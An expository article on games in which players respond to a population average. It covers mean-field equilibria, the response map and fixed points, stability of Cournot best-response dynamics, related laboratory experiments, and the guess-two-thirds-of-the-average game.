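# Large games in which each player responds to the population average

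## Best responses to an average, and when they form an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. In many of these situations, the others matter only through a single number. A wheat farmer cares about the total harvest because it sets the price, but not about which farm grew what. A commuter cares how many cars are on the bridge, regardless of who drives them. In such games, each player responds to the population average, the mean of all players' actions.

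A player's payoff is u(a, A), where a is the player's own action and A is the population average. A best response to A is an action that gives the player the highest payoff given that average. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action. Here, that means everyone plays a best response to the average, and the average of those responses is the same A.

The game has a finite version with N players and a limit version with a continuum of players, as many as there are points on a line. In the N-player game, if the average includes a player's own action, raising that action by one unit raises the average by 1/N, and a careful player allows for this. In the limit game, no single player can move the average. An equilibrium of the limit game is called a mean-field equilibrium, or a Wardrop equilibrium in the traffic literature. It is usually much easier to compute than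 an N-player equilibrium, but real populations are finite, so it needs to be checked against the N-player game.

Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing producers already has this structure, and the German economist Reinhard Selten described the general class of "aggregative" games in a 1970 monograph. Selten wrote each player's action as a function of the total, added these functions up and looked for a total equal to the sum of the actions it leads to. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players. His problem came from a side job on a team that advised on transportation in Tel Aviv, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020) recount in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*. Around 2006, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in mathematics and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines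 in engineering independently extended the idea to games in which players control random processes over time. The name "mean-field games" comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the individual forces of a great many particles. In these dynamic games, an equilibrium requires a whole path of the population through time that results from the players' best responses to that path.

### The response map and the diagonal

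Suppose actions lie between 0 and 1 and everyone expects the average to be A. Each player picks a best response to A, and the average of these choices is F(A). The function F is the response map, and an average A with F(A) = A is a fixed point. In the limit game, if each player has a single best response to every average, the fixed points of F are exactly the mean-field equilibria. This holds even if the players differ, because F averages their best responses and only that average has to equal A.

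On a graph of the resulting average F(A) against the assumed average A, an equilibrium is a point where the curve meets the diagonal F(A) = A. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because F(0) cannot be less than 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because F(1) cannot be more than 1. Since F is continuous, the intermediate value theorem applied to F(A) − A implies that the curve meets the diagonal at some A from 0 to 1.

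Vives and Vravosinos (2024) explain in *Strategic complementarity in games* that the argument works even if F is discontinuous, as long as F has no downward jumps. An upward jump only moves the curve further above the diagonal, so the curve must still meet it later. A downward jump can take the curve from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. For example, if players choose between 0 and 1, with a payoff of 1/2 − A for choosing 1 and nothing for choosing 0, everybody wants 1 when A is below 1/2 and 0 when A is above 1/2. The response map therefore drops from 1 to 0 at A = 1/2 and skips the diagonal.

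The limit game still has an equilibrium. At A = 1/2 every player is indifferent, so half can choose 1 and the other half 0, which produces the same average they are responding to.

Schmeidler's theorem generalises this repair. It covers a continuum of players, each of negligible weight, who may have different tastes and who choose from a finite list of actions. Each player's payoff depends only on their own action and, continuously, on the share of the population choosing each action. (The shares are again an average if each action is coded as a list of zeros with a single one in it.) Schmeidler proved that such a game always has an equilibrium in which almost every player takes one definite action. Nash's theorem for finite games guarantees an equilibrium only if players may randomise, which is unnecessary with a continuum because different players can take different actions in the required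 proportions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give commuters choosing a bridge into the city as the standard example, and add that because traffic repeats daily, it is easier to believe that drivers guess the crowding correctly.

The exact statement requires a continuum of players. Carmona (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, constructs a game for any number of players n divisible by four. Half the players want to match the minority of the others, and half want to match the majority. No assignment of definite actions is an equilibrium, however large n is. At an even split, each majority-seeker has one more of the other n − 1 players on the opposite side than on their own, and so gains 1/(n − 1) by switching. That gain vanishes in the limit game, where the even split is an equilibrium.

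Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley objected that the usual mathematical form of the continuum makes players who are close together on the line act nearly alike, which fits badly with independent choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop that restriction, but exact equilibria can then fail to exist, and they prove existence only for approximate ones.

### Existence, uniqueness and convergence

People often confuse three separate questions: whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether players would ever reach it. Schmeidler's theorem proves only existence. In the one-dimensional case, the answers to the other two depend on the slope of F.

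The slope has a simple source. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, takes a continuum of identical players with a smooth payoff that is strictly concave in the player's own action, so that each has one best response. Differentiating the condition for a maximum gives

F′(A) = −(∂²u/∂a∂A) / (∂²u/∂a²).

The denominator is negative, so F slopes upward exactly when a higher average raises the marginal payoff of a player's own action. Actions are then strategic complements. If a higher average lowers the best response, they are strategic substitutes.

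Under substitutes, F is decreasing, so it crosses the rising diagonal at most once. *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) gives a two-action example, the pandemic game. Staying home yields a payoff of h, a number between 0 and 1, and going out yields 1 − p, where p is the proportion of the other players who are out. Going out is better when p is below 1 − h and worse when p is above it, so in the limit game the only consistent share of players going out is 1 − h.

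The equilibrium can be unique even if F is not decreasing. If the slope of F is below 1 everywhere, F(A) − A is strictly decreasing and equals zero at most once. Weak complements are therefore compatible with a single equilibrium, while strong ones typically produce several. In one of Vives's examples, traders put effort into finding a partner, and the return to effort rises with everyone else's effort along an S-shaped curve. F then crosses the diagonal up to three times, with a slope above 1 at the middle crossing. All traders are better off at the highest equilibrium than at the lowest, but no trader can move the group there alone.

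Convergence is about a process. Let everyone respond to yesterday's average, so that the average moves from A to F(A), then to F(F(A)), and so on. Suppose the slope of F always lies between −k and k for some fixed k below 1. Then F is a contraction: it brings any two averages closer together by at least the factor k. Apply this to the current average A and the equilibrium A*, which F leaves where it is:

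|F(A) − A*| = |F(A) − F(A*)| ≤ k|A − A*|.

After t rounds, the distance to the equilibrium is at most kᵗ times the initial distance, so the process converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

A slope far below zero passes the uniqueness test but fails this one. For example, if actions lie between 0 and 3 and F(A) = max(0, 3 − 2A), the only fixed point is 1. If the average starts slightly off, at 1.1, it moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6, 0 and 3, then keeps alternating between 0 and 3. The players never reach the equilibrium because they overreact to the previous average.

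Increasing maps cannot cycle like that. Suppose actions range from 0 to 2 and F(A) = 2A − 1, cut off at 0 and 2. The fixed points are 0, 1 and 2. From 1.1 the averages rise through 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 to 2, and from 0.9 they fall to 0. Repeated best response always converges in this example, but the limit depends on the starting point, and play reaches the middle equilibrium only if it starts there.

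These tests count fixed points of F, where everyone faces the same average. With few players, there can also be equilibria in which identical players act differently. For example, if each of two players wants to choose c minus the other's action, the only equilibrium with a common action is c/2, but any two actions that add up to c are also an equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos report that this cannot happen with N players under substitutes if each best response falls by less than one unit when the sum of the others' actions rises by one unit. Raising the others' average by one unit raises their sum by N − 1 units, so for a given response to the average, the condition gets easier to meet as the population grows.

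### A quadratic example

Let each player's payoff be

u(a, A) = −a²/2 + a(c + rA), with c > 0.

The first term is the cost of the action. The second is its return, which rises with the average if r is positive (complements) and falls with it if r is negative (substitutes).

In the limit game, a player takes A as given. Setting the derivative −a + c + rA to zero gives the best response a = c + rA, a straight line of slope r. For r below 1, this line meets the diagonal at the equilibrium c/(1 − r), which is 2c when r = 1/2. In that case, repeated best response from an average of zero gives c, 1.5c, 1.75c, 1.875c and so on, halving the distance to 2c each time. The factor 1/(1 − r) is a multiplier like the one Vives derives for complements in general. With r = 1/2, raising c by one unit directly raises each player's action by one unit, but the equilibrium rises by two because players also respond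 to each other's increases.

Now let there be N players and let the average include the player's own action. Raising a by one unit also raises A by 1/N, which adds ra/N to the marginal payoff. The condition for a best response becomes

−a + c + rA + ra/N = 0.

Players who face the same A must all solve this with the same a, so every equilibrium is symmetric. Setting A = a gives

a = c/(1 − r − r/N).

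If the average covers only the other players, the extra term never appears. The condition is a = c + rA again, the symmetric equilibrium is c/(1 − r), and N drops out altogether. For r = 1/2:

| Number of players | Average includes the player | Average excludes the player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4c | 2c |
| 10 | 2.22c | 2c |
| 100 | 2.02c | 2c |
| Limit game | 2c | 2c |

With two players, each exerts twice as much effort as in the limit game, because a player's effort makes that same effort more rewarding. When r = −1/2, each of the two players exerts less effort than in the limit game, 0.57c instead of 0.67c.

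Whether an equilibrium exists can also depend on the number of players. The formula applies only when r + r/N is below 1. If r = 0.7 and actions have no upper limit, the limit game has an equilibrium at 3.33c, but the two-player game in which the average includes each player's own action has none, because whenever one player raises their action, the other's best response rises by more. The definition of the average therefore matters in a small population, and papers do not always draw attention to it.

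### How far wrong the limit game can be

Take a symmetric mean-field equilibrium a* and have N players all choose it. How much could one of them gain by deviating? Let D be the width of the action set, meaning the distance between its two furthest points, and let L be the fastest rate at which a payoff can change as the average changes. If one player moves from a* to some other action a′, the average moves from a* to a new value A′ that is at most D/N away. Split the player's gain into two parts:

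u(a′, A′) − u(a*, a*) = [u(a′, A′) − u(a′, a*)] + [u(a′, a*) − u(a*, a*)].

The second bracket is at most zero, since a* is a best response when the average stays at a*. The first bracket is the difference in payoff from the same action at two averages no more than D/N apart, so it is at most LD/N. No player can therefore gain more than LD/N by deviating, and the profile is an approximate equilibrium with ε = LD/N. If the average excludes the player's own action, deviating does not change the average, and the profile is an exact equilibrium.

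*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) proves the same bound for actions with several components and for players who share constraints, such as a cap on the total load that electric cars put on a grid. The proof does not require the players to be identical or their actions to be equal.

In the quadratic example, the bound is much larger than the true gain. With c = 1, r = 1/2 and actions from 0 to 4, we have D = 4 and L = 2, so the bound is 8/N. If everyone plays 2, the best deviation is to 2 + 1/(N − 1), and it gains 1/(2N(N − 1)). For ten players that is about 0.006, against a bound of 0.8. The true gain shrinks roughly as 1/N² because a* maximizes a smooth payoff when the average is held fixed, so a small deviation changes that payoff very little.

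The bound does require an L that stays fixed as the population grows. Gradwohl and Kalai stress that having many players does not by itself make a game large in the relevant sense. If one more person going out can change somebody's payoff by a quarter, however large the population is, individuals never become negligible. When the payoff from going out has a slope of at most M, one person's effect on another's payoff is at most M/(N − 1).

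### Why the converse does not follow

The bound does not imply that every mean-field equilibrium has an exact N-player equilibrium close to it. Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, give a counterexample in which players choose 0 or 1 and everyone's payoff is the average choice. In the limit game nobody can affect the average, so everyone is indifferent and every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which all choose 0. With N players, each can raise the average by 1/N by choosing 1, so the only equilibrium is the one in which all choose 1, however large N is.

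The bound holds here, since with L = 1 and D = 1 it allows a gain of 1/N, which is exactly what a player gains by leaving the profile of zeros. But a small gain does not mean that the player is close to the best action. Where payoffs are nearly flat, a player can be far from the best action and lose almost nothing. At any finite N, exact optimisers still respond to the small gain, and this can take them to the other end of the action set.

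Barlo and Carmona propose a selection rule to deal with this. They suppose that each player believes that they alone carry a small weight ε in the average, and they keep only the equilibria under that belief that survive as ε goes to zero. In the 0-or-1 game, this leaves only the profile in which almost everyone chooses 1. They also apply the rule to an election in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. With a continuum of voters, any voting profile is an equilibrium, even one in which everyone abstains. Under their rule, almost everyone votes for their favourite party, unless virtually all voters share the same favourite.

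Inferring from the N-player games to the limit game is safer. If payoffs are continuous and the averages in a sequence of N-player equilibria converge as N grows, their limit is a mean-field equilibrium, because a profitable deviation in the limit game would already be profitable for some large N. So if the limit game has only one equilibrium, the averages cannot converge to anything else. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* contains a result of this kind for games with m copies of each original player. As m grows, the sets of equilibria converge to a single point whenever the limit game has a unique equilibrium.

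Paccagnan and colleagues also bound the distance between the two equilibria. They assume strong monotonicity, a stronger relative of the condition, important for road traffic, that options get worse as more people choose them. The distance, measured over the whole list of N actions, is then at most L/(α√N), where α measures how strong the monotonicity is. The quadratic example satisfies this assumption with α = 1 − r. For c = 1, r = 1/2 and actions between 0 and 4, the bound is 4/√N and the true distance is close to 2/√N.

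Without such a condition, the limit game may have several equilibria, and the N-player equilibria may approach only some of them. This happens, for example, when players move between two states to join the majority.

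## Firms choosing output against total supply

Cournot's model of 1838 is a wheat market with only a few farmers. N firms make the same product, and each chooses its output without knowing what the others will choose. The price then settles where buyers take the whole supply. With linear demand, that price is d − Q, where Q is total output and d is the price at which nobody buys any more. Every unit costs c to make, so a firm with output q earns

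q(m − Q), where m = d − c.

One more unit brings in the current margin, m − Q, but it also lowers the price by one on each of the q units the firm already sells. Profit is highest where the two effects balance, at q = m − Q. The right-hand side is the same for every firm, so in equilibrium they all produce the same amount, and adding up their outputs gives Q = N(m − Q). As in Selten's procedure, the equilibrium is a total that reproduces itself:

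Q = Nm/(N + 1), q = m/(N + 1), price = c + m/(N + 1).

There is exactly one equilibrium for every N, and every firm produces in it. A firm would produce nothing only if the price were at or below cost, and at that price its rivals would stop producing too.

With d = 100 and c = 1, the values in the main laboratory experiment below, the equilibria are:

| Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price |
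|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 33 | 66 | 34 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 79.2 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 98.02 | 1.98 |
| N → ∞ | 0 | 99 | 1 |

Combined profit falls from 2,450 with one firm to 1,568 with four and 810 with ten. A firm that expands lowers the price for every firm but considers only the loss on its own sales, which are a smaller share of the market when there are more firms.

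If unit costs differ, the equilibrium price is (d + N × average cost)/(N + 1), as long as every firm still produces. *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* (Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, 2008) gives an example where some firms don't. In it, d = 1, three firms have a unit cost of 0.8, and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. The formula would give each of the three expensive firms an output of −0.08. Instead, the fourth firm sells 0.4 as a monopolist at a price of 0.6, which is below the others' unit cost.

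In the table, the price falls with each new firm, and the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) shrinks toward zero. Both happen because unit cost is constant, but the second can happen without the first. In *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*, Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) construct a cost curve on which small producers have a higher marginal cost than large ones. Each new firm leads the others to produce less, which raises their marginal cost, and the price rises with every entry. The price still tends to marginal cost as the number of firms grows without limit.

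### Demand that grows with the number of firms

In the table, each firm's output approaches zero as the number of firms grows, which makes average output awkward to respond to. If the number of buyers instead grows in proportion to the number of firms, the price is d − Q/N, or d − A, where A is the population average of output, including the firm's own. A firm then earns q(m − A), and its equilibrium output is mN/(N + 1), which approaches m as N grows. The price is still c + m/(N + 1).

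In the limit game, a firm wants to produce at full capacity when A is below m and nothing when A is above m. As in the two-action example of the previous section, the equilibrium lies where the response map drops, here at A = m, where price equals cost. This is a valid competitive equilibrium, but it is hard to see how firms reacting to last period's price would reach it.

### Why simultaneous best response fails

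The trouble already appears in small markets. Let B be the average output of the other N − 1 firms. With fixed demand, the best response is

q = m/2 − ((N − 1)/2)B.

If demand grows with N, the constant becomes Nm/2 and the slope stays at −(N − 1)/2. This slope is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. By the slope tests of the previous section, the equilibrium is unique for every N, but repeated best response converges only for two firms.

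In these examples, which use the numbers from the table, all firms start with the same output and then respond to the previous round. Two firms that start at 40 move to 29.5, 34.75 and 32.1, converging to 33. Three firms that start at 30 alternate between 30 and 19.5 forever. Four firms that start at 21, only slightly above their equilibrium of 19.8, move to 18, 22.5, 15.8, 25.9, 10.7 and 33.5. Total output is then so high that each firm's best response is to produce nothing. When nobody produces, each firm's best response is the monopoly output of 49.5, so from then on the four firms alternate between 0 and 49.5.

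Starting from unequal outputs does not help total output converge. Each round halves the difference between any two firms' outputs but multiplies the deviation of total output from its equilibrium by −(N − 1)/2.

Economists usually credit this result to R. D. Theocharis, who published it in 1960. The Swedish economist Tord Palander had stated a more general version in 1939, which also covers curved response functions. Palander wrote in Swedish, but Cánovas and colleagues point out that he had presented most of the argument at a Cowles Commission meeting in 1936.

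Neither of them followed the process far enough from the equilibrium for the rule that output cannot be negative to matter. Cánovas and colleagues did so for more than four firms with equal costs. They found that play converges to the equilibrium only if total output starts at exactly its equilibrium value. From every other starting point, it ends in the cycle between zero and the monopoly output.

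Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that simultaneous best response ends either in equilibrium or in a two-period cycle, whatever the firms' unit costs and starting point. Longer cycles and chaotic paths therefore never occur, even when costs are unequal.

The last step of the proof uses the fact that higher output by the others never raises a firm's best response. If every firm produces at least as much in round s as in round t, then every firm produces no more in round s+1 than in round t+1, and at least as much in round s+2 as in round t+2. Liu and colleagues show that any cycle contains a round in which every firm produces its lowest output of the cycle. Every firm must then produce its highest output in the next round and its lowest again in the round after that. Since every firm's output is then the same as it was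 two rounds earlier, the cycle repeats every two rounds.

They also find that these cycles come in only three forms. In the first, all firms shut down every other period, as in the example with four firms. In the second, one or two low-cost firms produce in both periods while the rest produce only in alternate ones. Cánovas and colleagues give an example with d = 1, where three firms have a unit cost of 0.5 and one has a unit cost of 0.2. The low-cost firm alternates between 0.1 and 0.4, and the others between 0 and 0.2. In the third, no firm ever shuts down, which requires exactly three active firms, and their outputs all swing by the same amount.

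### Slower adjustment

Output fails to converge because all firms adjust fully at the same time. When the price is high, each firm expands as if no other firm would. Hefti, in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness*, likewise traces the strict conditions for convergence in symmetric games to simultaneous adjustment.

One repair is to let firms adjust only partially. If each firm moves a fraction w of the way from its last output to its best response, the deviation of total output is multiplied each round by

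1 − w(N + 1)/2.

This lies between −1 and 1 if w is below 4/(N + 1), so each firm must make smaller adjustments as the number of firms grows. Four firms converge if they move less than 80% of the way, while a hundred firms must move less than 4% of the way.

McManus and Quandt pointed out in 1961 that the linear model is stable for any number of firms in continuous time, where firms change output at a rate proportional to the gap between their best response and their current output. Firms then adjust gradually and cannot overshoot. Fisher reached a similar conclusion in the same year but remarked that the tendency to instability still rises with the number of sellers. Villanova and colleagues quote this remark and add "whatever that means". It has at least one clear meaning, since the bound 4/(N + 1) falls as the number of firms N grows.

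Firms can also reach the equilibrium if there is inertia, meaning that in each period each firm is allowed to change its output only with some probability, independently of the others. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, prove that four such firms reach the equilibrium in finite time if they choose from a finite grid of outputs that includes it. Their proof uses a potential, a single function that rises whenever one firm alone increases its profit. Here the potential is the margin multiplied by the outputs of all four firms. This equals any one firm's profit times the outputs of its rivals, so it rises when a firm increases its own profit while the others keep their outputs fixed. Eventually there is a run of periods in which only one firm moves at a time. During such a run the potential keeps rising, and the firms can stop changing their outputs only at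 the equilibrium.

In their simulations, where each firm had a two-thirds chance of being free to move in each period, the four firms took 26.5 periods on average to come within 1% of equilibrium. The same argument is much less reassuring for a large population. With twenty firms and the same two-thirds chance, each round on average multiplies the deviation of total output from equilibrium by −6, so it may take a very long time for a chance sequence of moves to bring the firms close to equilibrium.

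Stability can also improve when firms follow different decision rules. Theocharis's threshold assumes that every firm best-responds to last period's output, but *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) presents a model with mixed rules in which adding firms may enlarge the range of stable cases.

### Rising marginal cost

Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, argues that the paradox rests on a badly posed comparison. A firm with constant unit cost could supply the whole market by itself, so adding such firms means adding more potentially large firms. When economists talk about the move from oligopoly to competition, they mean replacing a few large firms with many small ones. Puu therefore gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the equilibrium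 then no longer loses its stability as firms are added.

A quadratic cost shows the mechanism with less algebra. Let producing q cost cq + kq²/2, so that marginal cost is c + kq and rises faster when k is larger. Let demand again grow in proportion to N. The best response to the others' average B is

q = (m − (N − 1)B/N)/(k + 2/N),

with slope −(N − 1)/(kN + 2). For k = 0 this is the old −(N − 1)/2. For any positive k it no longer grows without limit but tends to −1/k.

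Whether simultaneous best response converges in a large market therefore depends on the curvature of the cost function. It converges for every finite N if k is at least 1, but only for N below 3/(1 − k) if k is below 1. For k = 1/2, that means at most five firms. At exactly k = 1, convergence slows as N grows, and the limit game cycles.

None of this is visible in the equilibrium itself. Output per firm is m/(1 + k + 1/N), which tends smoothly as N grows to m/(1 + k), the output at which price equals marginal cost.

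If demand stays fixed instead of growing with N, and each new firm has the same cost curve as the old ones, the slope is −(N − 1)/(2 + k), and a given k only delays the instability until N reaches 3 + k. Making k grow in proportion to N restores the limit of −1/k. This is the quadratic counterpart of Puu's shrinking capacities, because splitting a fixed stock of equipment among more firms makes each firm's costs rise faster with output.

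In the limit, the response map is F(A) = (m − A)/k. This is the textbook cobweb model, in which farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price. A high price leads to a large harvest, which lowers the price and leads to a small harvest the following year.

The cobweb also bears on what firms can deduce before producing. A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly ruling out actions that are always worse than some other action leaves a single outcome. In *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Models*, Börgers and Janssen (1995) copy both sides of a market many times and prove that a large enough Cournot game is dominance solvable if and only if the cobweb process converges from every starting point. In the quadratic example, when k is below 1, even perfectly rational firms in a large market cannot deduce the equilibrium by elimination alone.

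### Four firms in the laboratory

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested the instability result directly. They recruited 48 people at Humboldt University in Berlin, almost half of them from outside economics and business, and put them in twelve markets of four firms each. The price was 100 minus total output, with a floor of zero, and each unit cost 1 to produce. All subjects knew this and knew that the market would run for 40 periods. After each period, they saw the others' total output, the price and their own profit.

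The experiment made it easy for subjects to find their best response. They had an on-screen profit calculator with a button that showed the most profitable output for any total the others might produce, and they used the calculator in about two periods out of three.

In six markets, every subject could change output in every period. In the other six, each subject had a one-in-three chance every period of having to repeat their previous output. If subjects best-respond, total output should end up alternating between 0 and 198 in the markets with free adjustment, and should settle at the equilibrium of 79.2 in those with inertia.

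Neither group of markets exploded:

| | Free adjustment | With inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction under best response | Swings between 0 and 198 | Converges to 79.2 |
| Mean total output, last 35 periods | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| Mean total output, last 20 periods | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Average standard deviation, first half | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Average standard deviation, second half | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Output averaged about 5% above the equilibrium in both treatments, and the difference in means was not statistically significant. Output became steadier over time, and the most common individual choices were around 19.8. The markets that were predicted to explode fluctuated less than the others, though this difference was not significant either.

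The reason is that people did not adjust as the theory of instability assumes. Only about 5% of their adjustments went exactly to the best response. With free adjustment, about half of the adjustments went in the right direction but less than 80% of the way, and 21.5% went in the wrong direction.

Huck and colleagues then estimated how far each change in output moved a subject towards three targets: the best response to the last period, the other firms' average output in that period, and the best response to the others' average over all past periods (fictitious play). With free adjustment, the weights were 0.43 on best response, 0.32 on imitating the average, and almost zero on fictitious play. They interpret this to mean that subjects mixed best response with imitation, or that some did one and some the other. If the first two weights are scaled up to add to one, best response gets about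 0.57, and a simulated market with these weights comes within 1% of the equilibrium in 6.5 periods on average.

Imitation stabilises the market because total output doesn't change when each of the four firms copies the average of the other three. Mixing imitation with best response therefore affects total output in the same way as partial adjustment, so the same bound applies and the market converges if the weight on best response is below 0.8.

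However, scaling up the weights probably overstates how strongly people reacted. It implies that a deviation in total output is multiplied by about −0.4 from one period to the next, while the measured autocorrelation was −0.04. The original weight of 0.43 implies 1 − 2.5 × 0.43, or about −0.07, which is much closer. Subjects therefore seem to have adjusted cautiously as well as imitated others. The evidence for imitation comes from individual choices, especially moves away from the best response, which caution alone cannot explain. Random experimentation could also account for some of those moves, and Huck and colleagues warn against judging such an ad hoc rule on one experiment.

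### Two firms, five firms and the pull of imitation

An earlier duopoly experiment seems to contradict this. Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, compared markets with stable and unstable equilibria. After a few periods, subjects played the stable equilibria in which both firms produce, but not the unstable ones. Huck and colleagues left the discrepancy to further research.

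Part of the answer may be that the two instabilities are of different kinds. With four firms and constant unit cost, total output overshoots while the differences between firms shrink, and adjusting cautiously prevents the overshooting. With two firms and an unstable equilibrium, the gap between the firms widens. If one produces slightly more than its equilibrium output, the other cuts back so much that the first wants to expand further. This happens even when both firms take small steps, so neither caution nor inertia can return them to equilibrium.

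This explanation does not account for everything Cox and Walker found. Under cautious best response, such a pair should reach an equilibrium at the boundary, where one firm produces nothing, but their subjects did not play those equilibria even when they were stable.

In *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, Rassenti and colleagues (2000) ran markets with five sellers, which gives a slope of −2 under constant unit cost. Averaged over time and across experiments, total output was again a little above the equilibrium. But it kept varying from period to period, and individual sellers did not settle on their equilibrium outputs. Huck and colleagues suggest that the large cost differences between sellers may explain this. The study had no comparison treatment in which best response should converge, so it is hard to tell whether the continued variation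 was related to the predicted instability.

Steeper marginal cost fixes the process in theory but has had a more limited effect in the laboratory. In *Cost Structures and Nash Play in Repeated Cournot Games*, Davis, Reilly and Wilson (2003) made marginal cost rise fast enough in three-firm markets that eliminating dominated outputs left only the equilibrium. Subjects played the equilibrium more often, but only when they also met new opponents after every decision. With fixed opponents, people have reasons to look beyond the current period, so the one-period best response no longer describes what is good for them.

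Total output also depends on what subjects can see. Copying the average keeps it constant, but copying the most profitable firm raises it. As long as the price is above cost, the firm with the largest output earns the most, so imitators keep expanding until price equals cost. With four firms, total output is then 99 instead of 79.2. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, markets were more competitive when subjects saw each rival's output and profit.

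Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2023), in *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, found the same in new 100-period experiments with three and four firms, though not with two. In the evidence they review, pairs sometimes collude, groups of three come close to the equilibrium, and groups of four or more typically produce above it. But the effect of seeing rivals' results may not last. In a 1,200-period experiment by Friedman and colleagues, groups of two or three competed hard for the first 50 periods, but after a few hundred they had learned to restrict output together.

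## Guessing two-thirds of the average

Each of N players writes down a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to p times the average of all the numbers, including their own, wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it. The usual value of p is 2/3. A player's best guess rises with the average, so guesses are strategic complements, whereas the outputs of Cournot's firms are strategic substitutes.

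*Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games* (Seel and Tsakas, 2017) reports that Alain Ledoux ran the game in 1981 as a contest with 2,898 players, and that Hervé Moulin brought it to economists' attention in a 1986 textbook. Economists also call it a beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest.

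### Eliminating guesses round by round

For p = 2/3, the target cannot be above 66.7, because the average cannot be above 100. Guessing 66.7 therefore weakly dominates every higher guess, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot be above 44.4, so the guesses between 44.4 and 66.7 are eliminated in the same way. After k rounds of elimination, the highest remaining guess is 100 × (2/3)ᵏ. This is 29.6 after three rounds and less than 1 after twelve, and only 0 survives every round.

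Each round of elimination requires another layer of belief. In round one, a player only has to avoid dominated guesses. In round two, the player must also believe that the others avoid them, and in round three, that the others believe everyone else avoids them. Reaching 0 takes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

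The response map gives the same answer. A player in the limit game who expects an average of A wants to guess 2A/3, and only A = 0 satisfies A = 2A/3. This fixed-point argument assumes that players predict the average correctly, while elimination derives the correct prediction from what players know about each other's rationality.

Common knowledge of rationality only justifies removing guesses that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. *On p-Beauty Contest Integer Games* (López, 2001) points out that the prize version has no such guesses if players may choose any real number. For example, guesses of 90 and 66.7 both win nothing if somebody else is closer. The elimination therefore also has to assume that players avoid guesses that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This extra assumption is unnecessary if players are paid by their own distance from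 the target, because 66.7 is then always better than 90.

### What the number of players changes

Payment by distance also gives each player a single best response. Let B be the average guess of the other N − 1 players. A player who guesses a moves the target to p(a + (N − 1)B)/N, and hits it exactly when

a = [p(N − 1)/(N − p)] B.

For p = 2/3, the slope is 0.5 with two players, 0.57 with three, 0.64 with ten and 0.67 in the limit game. It is lower in small groups because a player who guesses lower also lowers the target, and so has to guess even lower to hit it.

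When p is below 1, the slope is below 1 for every N. By the earlier slope tests, the equilibrium is unique and repeated best response converges to it. Elimination also leaves only the equilibrium, because each round multiplies the highest remaining guess by the slope. Börgers and Janssen found a similar link between stable adjustment and elimination in large Cournot markets.

When the prize goes to the closest guess, a player only has to be closer to the target than everyone else. If everyone else in a large group guesses 30, the target is about 20, but any guess between 10 and 30 wins the whole prize. Breitmoser (2012), in *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests*, shows that guessing the expected target is not generally a best reply in this version, even with more than two players.

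The two payment rules differ most when N = 2. Two-thirds of the average is then below the midpoint of the two guesses, and so closer to the lower one. When the closest guess wins, the lower guess therefore always wins, so 0 is weakly dominant, and a player can see this without assuming the other is rational. Under payment by distance, 0 is not dominant, because the best response to 60, for example, is 30.

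### How uniqueness fails

At p = 1, the slope is 1 for every N and the response map lies on the diagonal, so every common guess is an equilibrium. Every common guess is also an equilibrium in the prize version with more than two players. Seel and Tsakas note that with two players and a prize, any pair of guesses is an equilibrium, even if the guesses differ, because both are equally far from their average.

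At p = 4/3, everyone guessing 100 is an equilibrium for any number of players, but everyone guessing 0 is an equilibrium of the prize version only if there are at least three. If one of N players moves from 0 to a positive guess a while the others stay at 0, the target becomes pa/N. With two players, the target is 2a/3, which is closer to a, so the player who moved wins. With three, it is 4a/9, which is closer to 0, so that player loses. Seel and Tsakas derive the general threshold: everyone guessing 0 is an equilibrium if p is at most N/2. When players are paid by their distance from the target, it is an equilibrium even with two players, because the best response to 0 is 0.

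Seel and Tsakas also show that for p between 1 and N/2, common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out any whole-number guess, because each one is a best response to some belief that a rational player could hold about other rational players.

Whole numbers can add equilibria even when p is 2/3. Suppose everyone guesses 1 and one player drops to 0. The target is then (2/3)(N − 1)/N, which is at least 1/2 if there are four or more players, so the player who dropped gains nothing. López proves that everyone guessing a positive whole number x is an equilibrium exactly when

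x ≤ (1 − 2p/N)/(2(1 − p)).

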